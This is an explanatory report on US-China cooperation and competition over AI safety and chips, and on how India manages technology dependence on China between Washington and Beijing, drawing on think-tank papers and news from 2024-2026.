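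Chinese diplomats and scholars usually speak more warmly of cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University see a growing need for it. The current ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event as Bessent in New York and called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026, in Chinese).

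Even if it cooperates on safety, Beijing also rejects slowing down AI development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026). Its position on nuclear weapons suggests one reason. China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on cutting their arsenals because its own is much smaller. Beijing could see a freeze on AI the same way, since China has much less compute than the United States. Beijing would more readily accept a limit that left China room to catch up, but Washington would be harder to persuade.

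Some American companies want both a protected lead and cooperation on safety. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development, with rules for every leading American developer, outside audits and evaluators based permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Amodei also wants democracies to keep a large lead over China. The White House accord left out the idea of slowing down.

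Fist and colleagues combine the same aims, proposing to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power while keeping open the option of an agreement with China. This is coherent for the United States, and the race models discussed earlier support the view that a clear leader can be more cautious. The offer is less attractive to Beijing, which would have to help with safety while Washington tried to keep it behind. Companies also have a commercial interest in policies that hold back foreign competitors, though their worries about safety may still be sincere. Sharing warnings and testing methods avoids much of this conflict, because China can benefit from them whether or not it catches up.

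### Why accidents and not chips?

Concern about relative gains explains much of the choice, because preventing accidents does little to strengthen a rival, while selling it chips strengthens it directly. Promises about accidents also require few concessions. The United States had already made human control of nuclear launches its policy in 2022, so Biden gave up nothing by agreeing to it in Lima. Governments can also tell each other about an incident without revealing how to build a better model. American officials made a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they shared basic nuclear safeguards with Moscow but kept trade restrictions in place.

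Bessent says the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition, and that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also says that in Shenzhen Trump firmly opposed selling China any chip better than the H200. Keeping the subjects separate has protected the talks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

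Beijing does not fully accept the separation. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think-tank, says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington must take concrete steps to repair the harm done by the new rule. The two subjects also overlap in practice. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and American officials can easily interpret that as a request for American technology.

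### Have the agreements changed anyone's behaviour?

There is little evidence that the agreements have led either government to do anything it would not have done otherwise. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether China changed its nuclear procedures after Lima, and the United States had no need to change its own. The Geneva talks lapsed. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview says that the incident channel has opened.

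The agreements have not eased the competition. Since the September summit, Washington has tightened its limits on chips, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. China decided to keep supplying minerals to American buyers as part of the trade truce, and there is no evidence that the AI talks caused that decision.

The clearest change is that military officers and Treasury officials now meet their Chinese counterparts regularly, which makes it more likely that somebody would answer a call during a crisis. These contacts could matter a great deal if an accident happened, but they depend heavily on the two presidents getting on well. Asia Society warns that a channel created by a leader's endorsement will not become a lasting process unless agencies have the staff and authority to continue it. Biden's talks in Geneva had this weakness,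 and so does the new dialogue.

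## How is the China-India technology relationship described?

China is the rising power in its rivalry with the United States but the leading power in its relationship with India. Its economy is about five times the size of India's and its defence budget three times as large, according to *How China–India relations will shape Asia and the global order* (Bajpaee and Yu, 2025), a paper from the London think-tank Chatham House. The gap in manufacturing is wider, with China accounting for 28 percent of the world total in 2025 and India for 3 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *India-China thaw faces major economic tests* (2026).

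Many scholars call the relationship an *asymmetric rivalry*, in which India watches China much more closely than China watches India. Others think this asymmetry is shrinking. This matters because a government that sees its neighbour as a future competitor is more careful about what technology it sells there.

### Who watches whom?

The case that the rivalry is asymmetric rests largely on American and Chinese scholars whom the Indian defence analyst Abhay Kumar Singh discusses in *India-China Rivalry* (2021). Susan Shirk wrote in 2004 that the rivalry was one-sided, with Indians worried about China as a competitor and a military threat while Beijing paid India little attention, even after India's 1998 nuclear tests. John Garver compared official statements and policy journals from both countries and found deep concern about China in India, but no matching concern in China. He also found that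 China's public media systematically played down threats from India, so Chinese officials may have been more worried than they appeared.

Diplomatic careers show the same pattern. Bajpaee and Yu point out that six of India's last 14 foreign secretaries, its most senior career diplomats, had been ambassador to China or held posts that dealt heavily with it. China's last five foreign ministers had all served in the United States or another G7 country.

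Opinion polls are harder to compare because their questions differed. In 2023, 67 percent of Indians viewed China unfavourably, twice the typical figure for middle-income countries. In a Tsinghua University survey published in 2024, about 16 percent of Chinese respondents thought India was influential in world politics, while 43 percent thought it had little or no significant influence.

### Is the asymmetry shrinking?

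Singh accepts that China is much stronger and that the gap may grow. The disagreement is about how the two countries see each other. In research on international rivalry, two states are rivals only if their leaders see each other as competitors, possible military threats and enemies. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz compare this to a loving relationship, which needs feeling on both sides even if one side feels more. Singh concludes that a one-sided rivalry is a contradiction. But this is partly an argument about the word "rivalry", since two countries can be rivals even if one worries far more about the other.

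Singh also distinguishes a country's *principal rival*, the one it fears most, from its other rivals. China's principal rival in the 1950s was the United States, yet China went to war with India in 1962, so being a lesser concern to Beijing has not kept India safe.

The strongest evidence for Singh's view is that Chinese writing about India has changed. Lora Saalman found that attitudes in Chinese strategic literature began to shift in 2000 and changed faster after 2005, as the United States and Europe lifted sanctions and export restrictions on India. *The Science of Military Strategy*, which Chinese military scholars published in 2013, described deterring China as the main aim of Indian strategy. Singh finds a sharper tone from 2014, after Narendra Modi became India's prime minister.

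But Saalman also found that most Chinese analysts saw no direct military threat from India in the short to medium term. Much of the recent writing that Singh reviews comes from a yearly report on the Indian Ocean, whose contributors specialise in the region and probably rate India's importance higher than Chinese leaders do. The rivalry has become less one-sided, but the careers and polls above suggest that it is still far from equal.

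The asymmetry once ran in the opposite direction. Manjeet Pardesi, whom Singh cites, argues that the rivalry began on the Chinese side in 1947, when China's Nationalist government suspected India of designs on Tibet. At the time, Indian leaders saw China as a fellow victim of colonialism and a partner. They changed their minds after Chinese forces took over Tibet in 1950 and 1951.

### A contest over status and sovereignty

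Bajpaee and Yu think that the border dispute is a symptom of a broader contest between two countries that both see themselves as ancient civilisations and natural leaders of Asia. They observe that China has stable borders with nearly all its other neighbours. China accepts the colonial-era McMahon Line as its border with Myanmar but rejects it as its border with India. This comparison supports their view but does not prove it, because the land disputed with India lies beside Tibet, where Beijing is especially sensitive about its control. The Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, has lived in India since 1959, and the choice of his successor could cause another crisis.

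In the status dispute, India wants China to treat it as an equal, which China has been unwilling to do even when their economies were of similar size. China is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has not endorsed India's bid for a permanent seat, and India is the only South Asian country that has not endorsed China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In its account of the 2024 meeting between Modi and Xi Jinping, India called for a "multi-polar Asia and multi-polar world", while China mentioned only a multipolar world in its own account.

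According to Bajpaee and Yu, Chinese officials tend to see India's actions as moves in America's contest with China, which creates a security dilemma. When India buys American technology out of fear of China, Beijing takes the purchase as proof that India is helping the United States, and Beijing becomes more hostile. India then has more reason to turn to the United States.

The two governments still agree on many global questions. In 2022 and 2023, India voted with China 81 percent of the time in the UN General Assembly and with the United States 38 percent of the time. These votes have few consequences, so they are better evidence of India and China's shared resentment of Western dominance than of whether India would trust China with its data.

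### From Chinese investment to Indian bans

Chinese technology companies became important in India in the 2010s. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire*, a 2025 draft chapter from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think-tank, reports that total Chinese investment in India officially rose from $102 million in 2011 to more than $1 billion in 2016. The true amount was probably at least three times the official one. Alibaba, Tencent and others invested in Indian start-ups such as the payments company Paytm. Chinese apps made up 18 of the top 100 in India's Google Play store in 2017 and 47 in 2018.

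Politics had already begun to disturb this growth. After a 73-day military standoff in 2017 at Doklam, on the border between China and Bhutan, Chinese investment in India fell by about 12 percent that year. But Chinese apps kept growing more popular.

India began to require government approval for Chinese investments in April 2020, two months before the deadly clash in the Galwan Valley that many accounts treat as the cause of its restrictions. It introduced the rule because it feared that foreign buyers would buy Indian companies cheaply during the pandemic. China's central bank had recently acquired 1 percent of HDFC, a large Indian lender.

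The clash, which killed at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers, led to much broader measures. India banned more than 300 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, and kept the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G mobile network trials. It also barred Chinese companies from infrastructure projects, even as partners of Indian firms, and tax officials raided several Chinese companies. By mid-2024, India had rejected 40 percent of investment applications under the tighter rules and approved 15 percent, according to Bajpaee and Yu.

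### Dependence grew anyway

India's restrictions applied to apps, networks and investment, but its factories still needed Chinese parts. In the 2024 financial year, India depended on China for 56 percent of its electronics components, according to the Takshashila chapter. The Jakarta Post reported that India's goods trade deficit with China was $116 billion in 2025 and had already reached $91 billion for 2026 by August.

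Exporting more does not solve the problem. Indian factories assemble a growing number of smartphones, for example, but only 18 to 20 percent of the content is local. At that rate, each extra $100 of phones requires about $80 of imports, though not all from China.

China has several ways to use this dependence. In 2025 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, lost many of the Chinese staff who helped run its Indian factories. The Jakarta Post says the company withdrew them. The Takshashila chapter says Beijing was blocking Chinese employees from going to India in order to slow Apple's move out of China. It also says China held up the sale of tunnel-boring machines to India by the German company Herrenknecht. These claims rest on news reports, and outsiders can't easily tell how far the Chinese government was behind each decision.

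China imposed rare earth controls in April 2025 as part of its tariff dispute with Trump. The controls exposed the vulnerability of India's car and defence industries, although they were not aimed at India. India can therefore be harmed by a dispute between China and the United States in which it has no part.

### The thaw since 2024

By 2024 the Indian government had made calm on the border a condition for better economic relations, but Indian manufacturers wanted Chinese parts and investment, and visas for Chinese nationals. The finance ministry said that year that India would have to join China's supply chain, by importing or by accepting some Chinese investment. Bajpaee and Yu think India had left itself few good options. China probably wanted calmer relations with its neighbours before Trump returned to office.

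In October 2024 the two governments agreed to restore patrolling and grazing rights in two disputed areas of eastern Ladakh. The agreement did not settle where the border lies, and it left out Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Bajpaee and Yu wrote in 2025 that each side had 50,000 to 60,000 troops near the border.

Modi visited China in 2025, and direct flights resumed. India later relaxed its investment rules to let Chinese companies take stakes of up to 10 percent in Indian firms. It also promised decisions within 60 days on proposals in five high-technology areas, provided that Indians own most of each joint venture.

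Xi and Modi met in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, during a summit of the BRICS group of large developing countries. It was Xi's first trip to India in seven years. Xinhua's *Xi, Modi conduct in-depth exchange of views* (2026) reports that Xi told Modi the two countries were partners, not rivals. The Indian account put more emphasis on conditions. AP's *India's Modi and China's Xi seek to reset ties on BRICS sidelines* (2026) reports Modi's view that peace on the border was essential to broader ties.

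Xi also called the partnership a "strategic judgment" based on the two countries' stages of development. Indian specialists on China took this as a reminder that China is the more powerful country, according to Business Standard's *Managing expectations* (2026). The newspaper expected little progress on Chinese investment and technology. New tension had arisen in July, after people in Arunachal Pradesh reported seeing Chinese soldiers or graffiti in an unmarked border area.

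At the same summit, Xi offered to set up an open-source AI community for BRICS members, help them develop and use large language models, and provide training. He also proposed a shared cloud platform. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a mixed response to the plan in India. The Indian Express saw a possible alternative to American companies' closed models, while the Times of India raised concerns about security and dependence.

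### What Indian experts recommend

Indian experts agree that their country is too far behind, but they disagree about whom it should learn from. Varaprasad Dolla of Jawaharlal Nehru University looks mainly to the United States. In *The Race for Tech Supremacy between US and China* (2025), Dolla warns that India's technology gap with China will widen, which is especially serious because the two countries still dispute their border. Dolla wants India to raise its research spending from 0.67 to 2 percent of economic output, spread the money beyond a few elite institutions and obtain advanced technology through its partnership with Washington.

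China spends 2.56 percent of its GDP on research and has an economy five times the size of India's, so its total research spending is about 19 times India's. If India spent 2 percent, the ratio would fall to about six. India may find it harder to get this money from companies than from the state. Dolla notes that only one Indian company appears on lists of the world's top corporate research spenders by industry, compared with more than 18 Chinese companies.

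The Takshashila chapter also recommends learning from China. It attributes China's rise to causes including widespread schooling, foreign investment, fierce competition and a government that tolerated failed experiments. Chinese adults had an average of 7.5 years of schooling in 2010, compared with 4.4 in India. But the chapter suggests that China's most innovative years may be over. Foreign countries have become more suspicious, local governments are short of money, and new technology spreads slowly through Chinese companies, a weakness that Jeffrey Ding also identified. The chapter predicts that the American lead will widen.

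The British cybersecurity tests described earlier are evidence against the forecast, but a good year for Chinese AI does not refute a forecast that covers many technologies over about a decade.

Regardless of the forecast, the chapter recommends a "small yard, high fence", a phrase from the Biden administration for strict protection of a few technologies and openness in the rest. India has been stricter than the United States in some areas, for example by keeping out Chinese electric cars. The chapter would base each decision on whether a product matters to national security and whether Indian companies are already good enough to export it.

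| Matters to national security? | Can Indian companies already export it? | Recommended policy towards China |
|---|---|---|
| No | No, as with battery cells and machine tools | Welcome Chinese investment, imports and skilled workers |
| No | Yes | Combine tariffs with openness to investment |
| Yes | No | Seek Chinese investment through joint ventures |
| Yes | Yes | Keep limiting exchange |

Joint ventures in sensitive fields are the riskiest part of this scheme, because that is where a Chinese partner could learn most about India's weaknesses. They may still be better than buying finished products that Indian engineers don't understand. India's new investment rules take a similar approach, favouring joint ventures with Indian majorities.

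The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think-tank, wants India to build its own leading AI model. ORF's *The AI Race* (2025) divides countries into creators and users of AI and places India mainly among the users. It argues that DeepSeek proved a country could compete without unrestricted access to the best chips. It says India has the engineers and the market to attempt this but needs more investment.

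DeepSeek is an encouraging but incomplete example. The IndiaAI Mission has far more chips than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but many researchers and start-ups share them, and the final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek also benefited from an ecosystem that Beijing had supported for years. ORF puts Chinese government-backed venture investment in AI companies at about $209 billion over a decade.

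If Ding is right about diffusion, being mainly a user of AI is also less of a handicap than ORF suggests. ORF cites an IBM finding that 59 percent of Indian IT professionals work for organisations that use AI in their operations. IT professionals are not typical of the whole economy, but the figure suggests that adoption is a strength India could build on without owning the best model.

### How Chinese experts see India

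Chinese experts usually describe India as having good programmers but weak infrastructure and factories. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told the Global Times that open-source models would be one of the easiest places to start cooperating. Indian developers could adapt Chinese models to local needs instead of starting from nothing. China would then supply the models and India would build applications on them, an arrangement that suits Beijing well.

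Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies at Zhejiang International Studies University, is more doubtful. Hu thinks political mistrust and differences in ability will make it hard to turn the idea into projects, and complains that India often examines Chinese technology on security grounds.

Some Chinese scholars are dismissive of India. Responding to India's description of itself as a teacher to the world, Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University asked, "what would India teach the world?" The remark was about India's global role, not its technology, but it shows the attitude that Indian diplomats resent.

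The most optimistic views appear in Chinese state media, which have a political reason to promote the thaw. In one such article, *China and India face considerable scope for cooperation*, Chu (2026) interviewed the Indian investor Mahendra Swarup, who called the two countries' strengths complementary. India has software talent and digital public services, while China has hardware and experience of using AI on a large scale. Swarup would gain from more Chinese money in India, but the difference in strengths is real.

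### What India gains and risks

India gains most from Chinese components and production skills, without which it could not make phones cheaply enough to export, at least for some years. But China could withhold parts or engineers during a border crisis. Chinese investment in Indian factories would reduce that danger more than continued imports would, because the machines and trained workers would remain in India. The Takshashila chapter cites the economist Swaminathan Aiyar's argument that a large foreign investment is a bigger risk for the investor than for the host. This is true of a factory, which India could seize or regulate, but less true of telecoms equipment or apps, which could send information abroad.

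Open-weight models are a safer form of dependence on China. More Indian firms are building products on DeepSeek and Kimi to save money, according to Global Times' *What opportunities does China's AI wave present for Indian software companies?* (2026). A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations collapse, and can run it without sending customers' data to China. It would lose access to better versions if Chinese developers stopped publishing them. The model might contain hidden flaws or political bias, so Indian users need to test it.

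The cloud platform that Xi proposed carries more risk. If Indian companies stored data or ran models on computers that a Chinese organisation controlled, that organisation might be able to see their information or cut them off. India could therefore join the open-source community and stay off the cloud platform.

Gallo and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2021 India's AI research converged with China's and diverged from that of the United States. Indian and American researchers still wrote more papers together than chance would predict, but the margin had shrunk sharply. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a centre of AI research in its own right.

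This pattern may mainly reflect the growth of Chinese science rather than a political choice by India, since South Korea and Taiwan, which depend on American military support, moved in the same direction. The data also end in 2021, too early to show much effect from the Galwan clash. India benefits from reading and contributing to Chinese research, and published papers create much less dependence than imported parts do. Joint work in fields with military uses would need more care.

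### What China gains and risks

For Chinese companies, India is a huge market at a time when Western countries are closing theirs. Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to be generous, since India has more to lose by joining an American campaign against Chinese technology if it earns money from that technology. Widespread use of Chinese models would give China influence over the tools that Indian programmers learn.

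Indian companies also do business in China. ManageEngine, part of the Indian software company Zoho, plans to invest 425 million yuan (about $64 million) in China over five years. It has connected its products there to DeepSeek and other Chinese models because foreign services such as Google don't suit the Chinese market.

The main risk for Beijing is training a competitor, as Western companies once did in China. The Takshashila chapter gives the example of high-speed trains. In 2004 China offered Siemens, Alstom and others access to its railway market in exchange for their know-how. It later merged its own train makers into one company, CRRC, which became their leading global competitor. This history gives Chinese officials good reason to limit the movement of engineers to India while still selling it parts. They may be more relaxed about AI models, which Chinese companies already publish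 for everyone.

China can tolerate some risk because India is so far behind. The Takshashila chapter predicts that China will become more aggressive if the gap closes. This fits power transition theories, and it means India's success could make Chinese technology harder to get. India would do best to learn production skills now, while China still has little reason to fear it.

### India between Washington and Beijing

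The gap between China and India is much wider than the gap between the United States and China, which gives China little reason to act early against a challenger. India also can't threaten China with the loss of an essential technology, as China can threaten the United States with rare earths.

China and India's disputed land border makes technology policy less predictable. A clash between a few hundred soldiers in 2020 led to restrictions on phone apps and investment that lasted for years. The United States and China share no border, although a crisis over Taiwan could have a similar effect. An Indian company planning to depend on Chinese machines has to consider the chance of another border clash, whatever the two governments say about AI.

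Finally, the United States, a stronger third power, is courting India. In November 2026, two months after Xi's visit, India signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, covering chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that now has 24 members. Indian Defense News' *India Joins US-Led AI Supply Chain Security Pact* (2026) reports that members will draw up a common list of technologies that need more protection. Any harm to India will depend on that list. Indian phone makers could suffer if it covers ordinary electronics parts from China.

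American support has been modest so far. The Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) announced more than $85 million for trusted AI infrastructure across the Indo-Pacific, only about a third more than ManageEngine plans to invest in China. Access to American chips and models is worth far more to India than this money, but the AI Diffusion Rule and Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its best models in June 2026 showed that India cannot count on that access.

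These experiences strengthen the Indian case for *strategic autonomy*, the policy of working with several powers without depending on one. Having two suppliers gives India bargaining power, since each has a reason to offer better terms to keep India from moving closer to the other. But Beijing became more suspicious of India after the 2008 US-India nuclear agreement, and further cooperation with Washington on chips could make China less willing to send engineers and equipment. India will have the most choice in AI software, where it can run models from both countries, and the least in manufacturing, where Chinese parts are hardest to replace.
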